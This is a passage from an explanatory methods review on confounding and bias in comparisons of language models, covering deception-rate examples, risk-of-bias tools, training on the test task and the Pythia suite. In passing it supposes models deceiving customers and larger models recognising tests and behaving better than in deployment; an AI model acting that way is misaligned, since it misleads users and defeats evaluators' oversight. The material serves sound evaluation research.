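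Adjusting for capability can also create an effect that does not exist. Suppose a small model trained on ordinary data scores 40, and large size and better data each add 20 points. Better data also lowers the deception rate by 6 percentage points, for reasons unrelated to capability.

| Model | Capability score | Deception rate |
|---|---|---|
| Small, ordinary data | 40 | 10% |
| Small, better data | 60 | 9% |
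| Large, ordinary data | 60 | 15% |
| Large, better data | 80 | 14% |

With either kind of data, size increases deception by 5 points, all of it through capability. But the two models that score 60 on capability differ by 6 points in deception. A researcher who compares them would report that size increases deception by 6 points independently of capability, when the true figure is zero. The small model could reach 60 only with better data, so matching on capability has made the data unequal.

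A researcher can reasonably ask whether size affects deception other than through capability. Answering this question about a direct effect requires controlling for everything that influences both capability and deception, which here includes the data. It also matters when capability is measured. If the claim is that a new kind of post-training reduces deception, the model's capability before that training may be a confounder, because the training has not yet affected it, while its capability afterwards may be a mediator.

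### Runs that change midway

Developers often test intermediate versions of a model, called checkpoints, and may change the rest of the run in response. This resembles the HIV example, in which doctors decided on treatment partly from a cell count that earlier treatment had affected.

Suppose a developer tests every run halfway through post-training. The large models deceive in 20% of scenarios and the small ones in 10%. The developer then gives extra honesty training to every run above 15%. This halves the large models' rate, so all the models finish at 10%.

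Under this developer's practices, starting with a large model has no effect on the final rate. This is the intention-to-treat effect, for which assessors use Variant A. If every run had kept to its original plan, the large models would have finished 10 percentage points above the small ones. This is the per-protocol effect, for which assessors use Variant B. If a paper reports only "the effect of size", the phrase could refer to either effect.

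To estimate the per-protocol effect, researchers could use g-methods to give extra weight to the large runs that kept to the plan despite a high rate at the checkpoint. In this example the developer intervened every time, so the data lack overlap and there are no such runs to reweight. Even if the developer had intervened less consistently, researchers would need many runs and a record of each interim result and decision, and outsiders seldom have either.

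Developers can avoid much of this difficulty by writing their response into the recipe before the run starts. According to Sterne and colleagues, a change of treatment that the protocol allows, such as stopping a drug because of its toxic effects, is generally not a departure from the protocol. Similarly, a recipe could include the rule "add honesty training if the rate exceeds 15%". A run that gets the extra training has then followed its recipe, and the comparison estimates the effect of size under that rule.

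### Differences in testing

Researchers may also test two models differently, for example by giving one a longer prompt, a search tool or a more lenient scorer. These differences can distort a comparison as badly as any confounder, but they belong in a separate ROBINS-I domain, measurement of the outcome. They arise after the training run and change the recorded score without changing the model's parameters.

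It is useful to distinguish differences in testing from confounding because the remedies differ. Researchers can correct a difference in testing by repeating the test with the same prompts, tools and scoring for every model, which is usually far cheaper than another training run. A large enough difference in testing puts a result at critical risk of bias at the screening stage, however well the researchers controlled for confounding.

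Measurement error can differ between models even when the prompts are identical. A prompt may suit the format that one model learned in post-training and confuse another. Larger models might also recognise more often that they are being tested, and behave better than they would with real customers. Researchers would then underestimate deception more in large models than in small ones.

Sometimes a claim is about a model together with its tools. If a company wants to know whether its new product deceives customers more than the old one, it would need to test each product with its own prompt and tools, rather than giving both the same tools, because the prompt and tools are part of the product. A difference found this way can't be attributed to the models alone.

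### Where the analogy strains

Medical cohorts can include thousands of patients, while a comparison of models may include a few dozen runs. Those runs are often not independent. For example, eight models of different sizes from one family share much of their data and code, so any peculiarity in the shared data or code may affect all eight.

Adjusting for every factor in the table soon becomes impossible. A linear regression with size, nine other factors and a constant has eleven numbers to estimate, so with twelve models it could fit almost any results closely. König and colleagues report that researchers typically leave out most parts of the recipe and assume a simple relationship, such as an S-shaped curve between scale and test scores. This makes estimation possible, but the omitted parts may be the confounders.

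Undisclosed training recipes also make the questions hard to answer. Developers of closed models routinely keep even the parameter count secret, and developers who publish their models' parameters often don't publish the data mix. An assessor can answer "no information", but a form full of such answers is little help in judging the bias. Guessing the missing values can add further error. König and colleagues cite a method that estimates the parameter counts of closed models from how many facts they can reproduce. This method could overestimate the size of a model that reproduces more facts because it was trained on better data. If factual knowledge also helps a model deceive, estimated size would be associated with deception even if actual size had no effect. ROBINS-I counts such wrong estimates as errors in classifying the intervention.

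"Larger" can also mean several things. One developer may add layers, while another adds sub-networks, only a few of which process each token. König and colleagues list *consistency* among the assumptions behind causal estimates, meaning that a run's observed outcome is the one it would have under the treatment it received. This assumption only makes sense if the treatment is well defined. Researchers can define the treatment as one way of enlarging a model, or as a whole bundle of changes, such as one developer's move from last year's recipe to this year's. A sound estimate of the bundle's effect is useful to anyone deciding whether to adopt all of it, but it does not show which changes produced the effect.

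Perhaps the most awkward problem is that models can be trained on one another's outputs. Causal estimates usually assume no interference, meaning that treating one unit does not change another's outcome. Training runs can violate this assumption when a developer distils a large model into a small one or collects web pages generated by other models. The assumption can also fail in medicine, because a vaccine can protect people who did not receive it.

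Suppose every small model in an experiment was trained on a large one's outputs and copied its deceptive habits perfectly. The small and large models would deceive equally often, and the researchers would find no effect of size, even if the small models would have been more honest without the large ones. Random assignment would not solve this. The experiment would need a rule that no run may use another's outputs, which researchers comparing published models can't impose because those models are already trained.

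Training runs also have advantages over patients as subjects of study. A developer can repeat a run, keep a complete record of it, and test copies of the finished model as often as needed.

### Four types of validity

König and colleagues cover more ground than the confounding questions. They adapt four types of validity from the social sciences:

- **Statistical validity:** a finite sample gives a reliable estimate.
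- **Internal validity:** the estimate reflects a causal effect.
- **External validity:** the effect also holds for the recipe of interest.
- **Construct validity:** the treatment and outcome in the study match those in the research question.

Confounding threatens internal validity, so a study can do well on all four adapted questions and still fail on another type of validity. König and colleagues describe which types of validity each research strategy puts at risk, and call this the strategy's validity profile.

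| Strategy | Main threat | Other concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Train smaller models in place of the large one | External | Few, given enough runs |
| Use a cheaper change or a cheaper test in place of the real one | Construct | Few |
| Analyse existing models | Internal | Statistical, external |
| Compare treated and untreated items within one run | Internal | External |
| Compare items within one run with a theoretical baseline | Internal | Statistical, external or construct, depending on the method |

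Small training runs can accurately predict how a larger model will perform. DeepSeek's developers did this for a model with 67 billion parameters, using runs that took a thousandth of the compute. But other researchers found that small runs no longer reliably identified the best training data once other training settings changed. The only way to find out whether a result holds at a larger scale is to train a larger model.

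Research on privacy illustrates the threat to construct validity. To learn how easily a model leaks its training data, researchers often take a finished model and train it on some documents several times. In pretraining, a model typically sees a document once, and it tends to forget what it saw early on. König and colleagues conclude that experiments on finished models overestimate the leakage. These experiments measure a real causal effect, but it is the effect of repeated training after pretraining rather than of typical exposure during pretraining.

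Studies within a single run compare documents or words rather than whole runs. For example, a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, gives the most frequent fragments their own tokens, up to some limit. Fragments just inside and just outside the limit are about equally frequent, so comparing them estimates the effect of having a token. Both groups share the same training recipe, which removes the confounders in the table. Interference is still a concern, because training on one fragment changes parameters that the model uses for the others.

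Researchers testing the deception claim must often choose between small models trained for the purpose and published models of all sizes. Confounding is easier to control with the small models, but they may be too weak to deceive anyone. The published models include the ones people worry about, but they differ from each other in many ways besides the one being studied.

Pooling families can also hide differences in effect between them. Suppose size raises deception by 10 percentage points in families without honesty training and has no effect in families with it. If half the families have that training, the average effect is 5 points, which is wrong for every family. Sterne and colleagues exclude such differences from ROBINS-I because the average may still be free of bias. This is a serious omission for a developer considering one particular recipe, and the profile covers these differences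 under external validity.

### Two instruments from machine learning

Two 2026 reviews include risk-of-bias instruments made for machine-learning studies. Rezaee developed one of them, SRB-6, and applied it to the 43 studies that support the conclusions about language models and specialised models. Rezaee rated each study as having low, high or unclear risk of bias in each of six domains.

| SRB-6 domain | When the risk is high | Low | High | Unclear |
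|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline adequacy | No specialised model among the comparators | 21 | 6 | 16 |
| Information parity | One side has text or training data that the other can't use | 12 | 4 | 27 |
| Budget parity | Equal accuracy hides a cost difference of about tenfold or more | 4 | 2 | 37 |
| Contamination control | A later audit found test material in the training data that the study had missed | 4 | 1 | 38 |
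| Construct validity | A claim about structure or mechanism rests on accuracy alone | 15 | 4 | 24 |
| Evaluative independence | Only the system's own authors evaluated it | 26 | 17 | 0 |
| Total | | 82 | 34 | 142 |

Of the 258 ratings, 142 (55%) were "unclear". No study was rated unclear on evaluative independence, which a reader can usually judge from the list of authors. In the other five domains, 66% of ratings were unclear. Rezaee stresses that "unclear" describes a study's reporting, not its quality. For example, a study that never mentions contamination may have none.

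The low number of "high" ratings for contamination is not reassuring either, because a study can receive that rating only after somebody has audited it and found a problem. In a separate check of 12 important comparisons, Rezaee found that only four controlled or reported the computing budget, and four gave one side an advantage in information or pretraining data.

Only three of the 43 studies had low risk in at least four domains and high risk in none. All three were ablations, which remove part of a system to measure its contribution, or independent re-analyses. Rezaee takes this as support for the view that evidence holds up when researchers design it for scrutiny. The result also follows partly from the rating instrument, since an independent re-analysis automatically does well on evaluative independence. One person made all the ratings, so agreement between raters was not measured.

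Mai and colleagues structured their instrument, RoB-Route, more like ROBINS-I. Assessors answer two to four signalling questions in each of six domains, and fixed algorithms turn the answers into judgements. The domains are comparability with baselines, variation across runs, completeness of the reported outcomes, attribution of the effect to routing, integrity of the test data, and reproducibility.

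Of the 2,184 reports with an empirical comparison, 51% had a low overall risk of bias, 10% some concerns and 38% a high risk. Attribution was the strongest domain. In 85% of reports, researchers had removed, replaced or randomised the routing component to check that it caused the result. Outcome reporting was the weakest of the three domains that determine the overall judgement, with 27% of reports at high risk, mostly because they left out computing costs.

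The overall judgement depends only on baselines, outcome reporting and attribution. Mai and colleagues judged uncertainty and contamination in separate domains so as not to mix them with the validity of the main comparison. As a result, a study with one run and an unchecked test set can still count as low risk. Only 25% of the reports gave repeated runs or a measure of uncertainty for their main comparisons, and 95% of the reports that used pretrained language models did not address contamination.

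An early version of RoB-Route produced low agreement between raters, and the team revised it. In a pilot of the final version on 48 reports, two raters agreed on 77% of overall judgements (kappa 0.66) and 88% of judgements about baselines (kappa 0.80). The paper describes these raters as "automated evaluations" in one place and as "reviewers" in another. If they were language models, the figures measure agreement between two automated ratings, which is weaker evidence than agreement between human experts. People checked the judgements on another 60 reports and found that 93.3% followed the scoring rules. Nobody has yet validated the tool outside the review.

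These kappas from RoB-Route are higher than the 0.396 that Saadi and colleagues found for confounding judgements with the 2016 version of ROBINS-I. However, they come from a single project, while the 0.396 came from separate review teams working without shared instructions.

SRB-6 and RoB-Route are better suited than ROBINS-I to many machine-learning papers, in which researchers propose a method and compare it with alternatives. Both cover problems that the confounding questions leave out, such as contamination. But neither has a separate domain for post-training, release date or descent from another model. In a comparison of published models, an assessor could find no fault with the baselines, budgets and test data and still miss the honesty training that only the large models received.

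## How far can training on the test task distort a comparison?

Exposure to the test task was one of the confounders listed for the deception claim. Nobody has measured how much it affects deception, but researchers have estimated that it has a large effect on benchmark scores. The main study is *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024), which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025.

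Training on the test task means using knowledge of an evaluation task during training. It differs from contamination as working through practice papers differs from seeing the actual exam. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider training on the test task acceptable, or at least unavoidable.

Developers train on the test task in several ways. The developers of Qwen, OLMo 1.7 and MAP-Neo included instruction data in pretraining, and those of StableLM 2 rewrote some of their pretraining text to look more like question answering. The developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their data mixes by comparing benchmark scores across alternatives, which can favour text that resembles the benchmarks even if nobody deliberately looks for it.

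### Newer and older models at equal compute

The study's two main benchmarks are MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, and GSM8K, which has multi-step maths problems. Both were very influential from 2022 to 2024. The newest models in the study date from mid-2024, so the scores are out of date, but researchers still use the method.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models (pretrained but not post-trained) with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They estimated each model's pretraining compute, in arithmetic operations (FLOPs), as six times its parameters times its training tokens. They split the models at November 2023 because in late 2023 technical reports began to mention practices like those above. Moving the split to September 2023 or January 2024 did not change the findings.

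The regression is

*A* = *α* · max(0, log *C* − *c*) + *θN* + *r* + *ε*.

- *A* is the model's accuracy on the benchmark.
- *r* is the accuracy of random guessing, which is 25% for questions with four options.
- *C* is pretraining compute, and *c* is the value of log *C* at which scores start to rise. Below it, the first term is zero and an older model is expected only to guess.
- *α* is the gain in accuracy for each further unit of log *C*.
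- *N* is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so *θ* is the average lead of newer models at equal compute.
- *ε* is the variation that the other terms leave unexplained.

Suppose scores on a four-option test start to rise above the 25% expected from guessing at 10²² FLOPs, each tenfold increase in compute adds 20 points, and *θ* is 7 points. An older model with 10²³ FLOPs should then score 25 + 20 = 45%, and a newer one with the same compute 52%. The equation simplifies by giving newer models the same lead at every level of compute, but it accounted for over 90% of the variance in the real scores. The standard errors allow for the dependence between models from the same family.

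At equal compute, newer models scored about 7 points higher than older ones on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K, and both gaps were statistically significant. Better architectures, cleaner data or more training on the test task could explain these gaps, and the regression can't separate these explanations.

### Giving every model the same preparation

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues couldn't measure how much each model had trained on the test task, so they tried to make the amount equal by fine-tuning every model on the same data before testing it. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from the training sets of other benchmarks, and for GSM8K they used about 600,000 maths problems.

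After this adjustment, the newer models' lead was small and not statistically significant on either benchmark, and on MMLU it was estimated at −0.5 points. Older models gained far more from the fine-tuning than newer ones, and some rose more than ten points from chance level, as expected if the newer models had already received most of this training.

The fine-tuning settings might have suited older models better. To check this, the researchers let each newer model use whichever of five learning rates gave it the highest MMLU score, while older models kept their original rates. The estimate moved only from −0.5 to +0.5 points.

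At equal compute, models trained on both English and Chinese beat those trained mainly on English by 9 points on MMLU and 12 on GSM8K. These gaps also became small and non-significant after the adjustment, so they are weak evidence that Chinese text improves a model's knowledge and mathematics. Many of the bilingual models were newer, which means this result is not fully independent of the main one.

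### Recreating the gap

If training on the test task explains the newer models' lead, giving older models that training should produce a similar lead. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues copied each older model trained with at least as much compute as the smallest newer one, then fine-tuned the copies on the task data. The copies led the originals by slightly more than newer models had led older ones, plausibly because some newer models may not have trained on the test task. When the researchers fine-tuned both groups further, the lead disappeared.

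This part of the study is a controlled experiment, since each copy differs from its original only in the fine-tuning. It shows that training on the test task can produce a gap of the observed size, but it can't show that the newer models' gap arose that way.

The other check changed the test format rather than the models. ARC Challenge has school-level questions and HellaSwag tests common sense. Evaluators usually score both in the "cloze" format, in which the model sees no list of options and its answer is the option it rates as the most probable continuation of the question. In this format, newer models had no significant lead. When the researchers instead listed all the options and asked the model to pick one, as MMLU does, the newer models had a large lead. Fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions removed that lead. Switching MMLU to the cloze format also almost eliminated the newer models'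 lead on it.

A model that had memorised the answers should have done better in both formats, so contamination is an unlikely explanation. The newer models were better at answering multiple-choice questions, but the cloze scores don't show that they knew more. This is also a measurement problem for anyone using MMLU to compare knowledge.

### Confounder or mediator?

The study's title calls test-task training a confounder, but it appears as a mediator in Appendix B. Both terms are right, depending on the question. In a study of whether newer models score higher than older ones, test-task training is a mediator between date and score. It becomes a confounder when the question is whether a new architecture raises scores, because test-task training and the architecture became more common over the same years.

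The causal diagram in Appendix B has four variables: whether the model is newer, its compute, its test-task training and its accuracy. Being newer can affect the other three. Compute can affect test-task training, since a larger dataset may contain more task-like text, and compute and test-task training both affect accuracy. The researchers interpret the fine-tuning as an intervention that sets test-task training to the same level in every model. Any lead that newer models still have at equal compute must then be due to something other than test-task training. The researchers estimate how much of the original lead was due to test-task training from how much fine-tuning changed each model's score.

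| Newer models' lead at equal compute, in points (standard error) | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Through test-task training | 7.1 (1.8) | 16.8 (3.2) |
| By any other route | −0.4 (0.9) | 0.0 (3.2) |

In the second row, the standard error of 3.2 points gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly −6 to +6 points for GSM8K, so other improvements could still account for about a third of the original 19-point lead. The MMLU estimate is much more precise.

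These estimates also assume that training on the test task stops helping beyond some amount, and that the fine-tuning took every model to that point. Otherwise the models would still differ in preparation after the adjustment. The older models caught up, which is some evidence that the benefit does level off. The analysis also assumes that the effects are additive, so that test-task training raises a large model's score by the same number of points as a small model's.

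The diagram also leaves out the developer. A wealthy developer may use more compute and employ more people to clean the data. In that case, the regression would attribute some of the benefit of clean data to compute, which could distort the comparison between newer and older models.

Finally, the argument assumes that fine-tuning after pretraining has much the same effect as task-like data during pretraining. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested this indirectly by training a classifier to tell older models from newer ones by their compute and score. It was right 65% of the time for MMLU and 74% for GSM8K. After the older models were fine-tuned, it was right only about 52% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

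*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) provides more direct evidence. Researchers trained over 500 models, varying how they selected the pretraining documents. They ranked documents by similarity to the benchmarks' training questions and removed text that overlapped with the test questions. Models trained on the top-ranked documents needed about half as much compute to match the scores of models trained on DCLM-Baseline, a strong public dataset, though they lost some of their broader abilities. The researchers controlled how much benchmark-like text the models saw in pretraining, so differences between developers cannot explain the result. The gain over DCLM-Baseline may understate the effect because, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues point out, the creators of that dataset had used a popular post-training dataset as a guide when filtering it.

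### What does the adjusted score measure?

König and colleagues call the adjustment powerful but object that it threatens construct validity by changing the research question. The original question is how pretraining affects a model's capability, but the scores after fine-tuning show how well each model adapts to the test task.

Suppose one developer includes many maths problems in pretraining and another includes none. The first model solves 60% of the test problems and the second 20%. After identical fine-tuning, both solve 65%. The maths problems raised the first model's original score by 40 points, and a user who downloads both models today will notice the difference. The scores after fine-tuning show that the second developer could catch up with a little extra training. Whether training on the test task distorts the comparison therefore depends on what the benchmark is supposed to measure.

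How serious the objection is depends partly on whether fine-tuning adds new abilities or brings out existing ones. To study what fine-tuning changes inside 18 models, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, replaced it with a much simpler change: they added a set of numbers to each layer's internal state that was the same for every question. On 17 tasks this raised average accuracy from 62.0% to 74.6%, while a standard fine-tuning method reached 74.5%. Because the added numbers never vary, any difference between the answers to two questions must come from computation in the original model. Gröger and colleagues conclude that the base model already has the capacity for the task.

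If that is right, we can learn a good deal about what pretraining produced from a model's score after fine-tuning. But the conclusion does not apply to everything. The part of the change common to all inputs preserved 85% of the gain on ordinary tasks, but only 74% on tasks with an arbitrary rule, such as a letter cipher, that the models could learn only from the fine-tuning data. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also used far more data than a model needs to learn a format, and hundreds of thousands of worked maths problems may well teach some mathematics.

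*No Second Run* (2026) supports the distinction König and colleagues draw. It compares checkpoints of a model by their scores before post-training and by how much they gain from it, and finds that the scores do not fully capture the gains. Current ability and adaptability are related, but a researcher studying one shouldn't report only the other.

### Rankings and measures of progress

Before the adjustment, Qwen 1.5 models outperformed Llama 2 and Pythia models at every level of compute, and no Pythia model did better than chance. Afterward, the three families followed much the same curve. Across all 56 models, the adjustment changed a model's GSM8K rank by 7.7 places on average and 21 at most. On MMLU, the average change was 4.8 places and the largest was 16.

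Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also measured progress since November 2023 by how much newer models had raised the best score at each level of compute. The adjustment cut this improvement to about a sixth of its original size. Part of the remaining progress is in lower running costs, which this measure doesn't count. For example, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters matched Llama 2 with 70 billion at similar training compute and is much cheaper to run.

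Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) applied the same adjustment to 61 models and 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, a follow-up that shares two authors with the original study. They used Kendall's tau to measure how well the rankings on two benchmarks agreed. Tau is the share of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average tau rose from 0.52 to 0.76, so the share of model pairs in the same order rose from about 76% to 88%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

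Greater agreement does not show that the adjusted rankings are more accurate, since fine-tuning could itself create a common pattern. Zhang and colleagues have some evidence against that possibility. Base models that were better at predicting text before the fine-tuning also tended to score higher on the benchmarks afterwards. However, they left out six benchmarks on which fine-tuning behaved oddly, for example by failing to improve more than a fifth of the models, so the results cover tasks on which the method works. They call the adjusted score a model's "potential" and recommend unadjusted scores for judging a model that is ready to deploy. In doing so, they largely accept the distinction made by König and colleagues.

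### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

An ability is called emergent if models perform near chance up to some scale and then improve sharply. MMLU and GSM8K were prominent examples. Emergence matters for forecasting because, as König and colleagues note, researchers can't use small training runs to study a behaviour that appears only in larger ones.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned the older models in stages and tested them along the way. Without fine-tuning, MMLU scores began to rise at around 10²² FLOPs, the compute of a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters. After fine-tuning on 64,000 practice questions, they began to rise at around 6 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, the compute of a Pythia model with 410 million parameters. Scores also improved steadily with compute instead of jumping suddenly. A straight line relating accuracy to log compute explained 63% of the variance before fine-tuning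 and 95% after. GSM8K scores followed a similar pattern.

Other researchers had argued that emergence is often an artefact of scoring. Accuracy gives no credit to a model that is getting closer to the right answer, so gradual improvement can look sudden. But MMLU scores still rose sharply when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used the Brier score, which accounts for the probability a model gives each option. Switching the questions to the cloze format did make the improvement smooth, even when measured by accuracy.

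*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) reports a similar effect of test format during a single model's pretraining. The model became competent at completing factual sentences after 70,000 training steps, at multiple-choice questions after 99,000, and at negated multiple-choice questions only after 868,000. A researcher who used only negated multiple-choice questions would conclude that the model learned the facts far later than it did.

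These results undermine the inference that the knowledge itself appears suddenly at a certain scale. It is still true that a small model that hasn't been trained on multiple-choice questions fails MMLU and a larger one passes. The results also cover only a few benchmarks, and an ability that small models can't acquire from fine-tuning might still emerge suddenly.

### Newer benchmarks and reasoning models

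Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues repeated their analysis on five harder benchmarks from a 2024 leaderboard, which the leaderboard's creators had chosen partly to avoid contamination. Newer models outperformed older ones on all five at equal compute. The researchers reused the models they had fine-tuned for MMLU and GSM8K.

| Benchmark | Newer models' lead after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| GPQA (science) | 0.2 points or less, not significant |
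| MuSR (reasoning) | 0.2 points or less, not significant |
| BBH (reasoning) | 1.5 points, not significant; 40% smaller than before |
| MMLU Pro (knowledge) | 2.4 points, significant; 19% smaller than before |
| MATH Level 5 (mathematics) | Over 1 point, significant; 33% smaller than before |

They suggest that the fine-tuning data suited the last two benchmarks poorly. For example, MMLU Pro questions have ten options, while most of the fine-tuning questions had four. When they cut MMLU Pro to four options, the lead fell to 1.6 points and was no longer significant. This explanation is reasonable, but the lead may also reflect real progress. If we attribute every surviving lead to unsuitable fine-tuning data, no result could count against the hypothesis.

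*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026), from a different research group, extended the idea to reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems at length. Wang and Heckel found that supervised fine-tuning can be an unstable adjustment, since the same model's accuracy on a maths benchmark varied by over 16% depending on which of four datasets they used. They therefore used reinforcement learning instead. They first train the model on a single question with a known answer, then on the benchmark's own questions, rewarding it for agreeing with the majority of its own attempts. The training uses no other correct answers, and the model's accuracy was almost as high on questions held back from it.

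Wang and Heckel compared Qwen2.5-Math, a 7-billion-parameter maths model, with several versions that other researchers had trained further for reasoning. Those versions led by an average of 27 points before the adjustment and by almost nothing after it. One exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which was distilled from a stronger model and kept its lead.

Wang and Heckel infer that many reported gains in reasoning are really gains in familiarity with the task, but their comparison supports a weaker conclusion. They took the unadjusted scores from earlier papers but measured the adjusted ones themselves under uniform conditions, so some of the original 27 points may have come from differences in testing. More importantly, several of the rival versions owed their lead to reinforcement learning on maths problems, and the adjustment gives the base model the same kind of training, much like giving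 the drug to the control group in a drug trial. The result shows that the base model can catch up with very little labelled data, but not whether it learned the format or learned to reason better.

The adjustment also has practical limits. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues needed about 10,000 hours on H100 chips to fine-tune their models and 400 to test them. They acknowledge that suitable training data may be expensive or may not exist, and that the method may not correct for training on task data that a developer keeps private. In a small test by Wang and Heckel, evaluation with supervised fine-tuning took 32 times as long as ordinary evaluation, while their own method took 6.6 times as long. But their method is poorly suited to tasks such as writing code, where agreement among a model's attempts is not a reliable sign that they are correct.

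## What do controlled model suites such as Pythia hold constant?

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues had to correct for differences between models that others had trained. Researchers with enough computing power can avoid many of those differences by training the models themselves. In a controlled model suite, one or a few parts of the training recipe vary and the rest stays the same.

Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) introduced the widely used Pythia suite. They trained models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on the Pile, a public collection of English-language text. They trained each size twice, once on the original Pile and once on a version with near-duplicate documents removed. Each of the 16 models trained on about 300 billion tokens, and all eight sizes trained on the same version of the Pile saw the same text in the same order.

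Each Pythia model has 154 public checkpoints: one from before training, ten from the first 512 steps, and one for every 1,000 steps (about 2.1 billion tokens) after that. Anyone can also reconstruct which text went into each training step.

Biderman and colleagues put consistency ahead of performance. They trained every model with the same large batch size, although many researchers believed small models needed smaller batches. They also gave every model an internal layout that other developers recommended only for models above about 6 billion parameters. To their surprise, the small models performed about as well as models of the same size from OPT, an earlier family.

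This design does well on the adapted ROBINS-I questions when the claim is about size. An assessor could answer "probably yes" to question 1.1, with some doubt about the learning rate, because all eight models in a set have the same developer, tokenizer, data mix, number of tokens and exposure to test tasks, and none has had post-training. The answer to question 1.2 is "yes" because the settings and data are public. Question 1.3 is a problem only if a researcher then matches the models on capability. Question 1.4 is harder to answer because the suite has only one run of each kind.

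Comparing the two versions of the corpus is harder. The deduplicated Pile has 207 billion tokens, so its models are trained on it about one and a half times. The original has 334 billion, so its models are trained on only part of it. At the end of training, a difference between two models of equal size could come from the duplicates or from the second pass. Comparing checkpoints from the first two thirds of training avoids this problem. Biderman and colleagues found no clear benefit from deduplication, and no evidence that the second pass lowered benchmark scores.

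### Rerunning the end of training

With the data and checkpoints available, researchers can go back to a late point in training and repeat the rest with one change. Biderman and colleagues did this to test whether the pronouns in pretraining text affect gender bias. They repeated the last 7% of training (21 billion tokens) for models with 70 million, 410 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, using the same text but with feminine pronouns in place of masculine ones. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, they also repeated the last 21% of training in this way.

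WinoBias measures how often a model picks the pronoun that fits an occupation's stereotype. Training on the altered text made this less common at all four model sizes, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model switched to picking the pronoun that goes against the stereotype more often than not. Bias also fell on a second test, CrowS-Pairs, most clearly in the larger models. The models' general ability to predict text barely changed.

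The original run and the rerun are identical until they separate, and after that their training data differs only in the pronouns. Models trained on two different corpora would differ in many other ways. Biderman and colleagues did not report a rerun with an irrelevant change, such as swapping the names of two months, which would show how far two runs drift apart after any small change to the data. But such drift is unlikely to explain a shift in the same direction at four model sizes.

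The meaning of the shift is less clear. If half the occupations in a test are stereotypically male and half female, a model that always chose "she" would score 50%. A fall towards 50% could therefore reflect a general preference for feminine pronouns rather than weaker stereotypes. Such a preference can't explain the result for the largest model, whose score fell below 50%.

The effect was also stronger in larger models. Biderman and colleagues suggest that these models learn more complex relationships between occupations and pronouns. But the 21 billion tokens of altered text amounted to 300 tokens per parameter for the smallest model and 3 for the largest one they retrained.

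### What else changes with size

Several other settings change along with the number of parameters in Pythia, including the number of layers (successive stages of computation) and the width (how many numbers represent each token inside the model).

| Parameters | Layers | Width | Learning rate | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 6 | 512 | 0.00100 | 4,300 |
| 160 million | 12 | 768 | 0.00060 | 1,900 |
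| 410 million | 24 | 1,024 | 0.00030 | 730 |
| 1.0 billion | 16 | 2,048 | 0.00030 | 300 |
| 1.4 billion | 24 | 2,048 | 0.00020 | 210 |
| 2.8 billion | 32 | 2,560 | 0.00016 | 110 |
| 6.9 billion | 32 | 4,096 | 0.00012 | 43 |
| 12 billion | 36 | 5,120 | 0.00012 | 25 |

Adding parameters changes a model's shape, and in Pythia the shape does not change smoothly with size. The 1.0-billion-parameter model is twice as wide as the 410-million-parameter model but has eight fewer layers. An ability that depends mainly on depth could get worse between these two sizes, and a chart of performance against size would show a puzzling dip. The 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter models are easier to compare because they have the same depth and differ mainly in width, with a small difference in learning rate.

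Pythia's learning rate falls by a factor of about eight from the smallest model to the largest, because larger models usually need lower rates. But the chosen rates may not suit every size equally well, and any mismatch becomes part of the apparent effect of size.

Every Pythia model trains on the same number of tokens, so the number of tokens per parameter falls from about 4,300 for the smallest model to 25 for the largest. Biderman and colleagues could have held this ratio constant instead, but they could not have held both constant because the models differ in size.

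The meaning of "the effect of size" depends on whether a suite fixes the number of training tokens or the ratio of tokens to parameters. With a fixed number of tokens, the comparison shows what extra parameters add when a developer has a given amount of text. With a fixed ratio, it shows the effect of enlarging the model and the dataset together, as developers often do in practice. The 2022 Chinchilla study recommended about 20 tokens per parameter as the best use of a given amount of compute. By that standard, the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model is close to balanced, while the 70-million-parameter model was trained on about 200 times the recommended amount of text.

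Such long training can even harm small models. In *PolyPythias*, Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) studied Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters. Between about step 10,000 and step 100,000, accuracy fell at every size except the largest, and it fell most sharply in the smallest models. Earlier research attributes this decline to the narrow width of small models. Part of the gap between small and large models at the end of training may therefore be due to how long the small ones trained.

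Researchers can use Pythia's checkpoints to compare models at equal ratios of training tokens to parameters. The 1.4-billion-parameter model, for example, reaches 25 tokens per parameter near step 17,000. But its learning rate is still high at that point because the rate declines over the whole run. A run planned to stop there would have lowered the rate sooner and probably produced a better model.

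### One run of each kind

Biderman and colleagues trained each combination of size and corpus once, so the suite alone can't show how much a result depends on the random seed. Van der Wal and colleagues added nine runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, bringing the total at those sizes to fifty. Each new seed changed both the starting parameters and how documents were grouped into batches, so the study measures their combined effect.

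Average accuracy was similar across seeds, but the answers to individual questions differed. By the end of training, agreement with a reference run of the same size had a kappa of only about 0.5, so two runs can have almost the same score and fail on different questions. Findings about how a model responds to particular prompts might therefore change with another seed.

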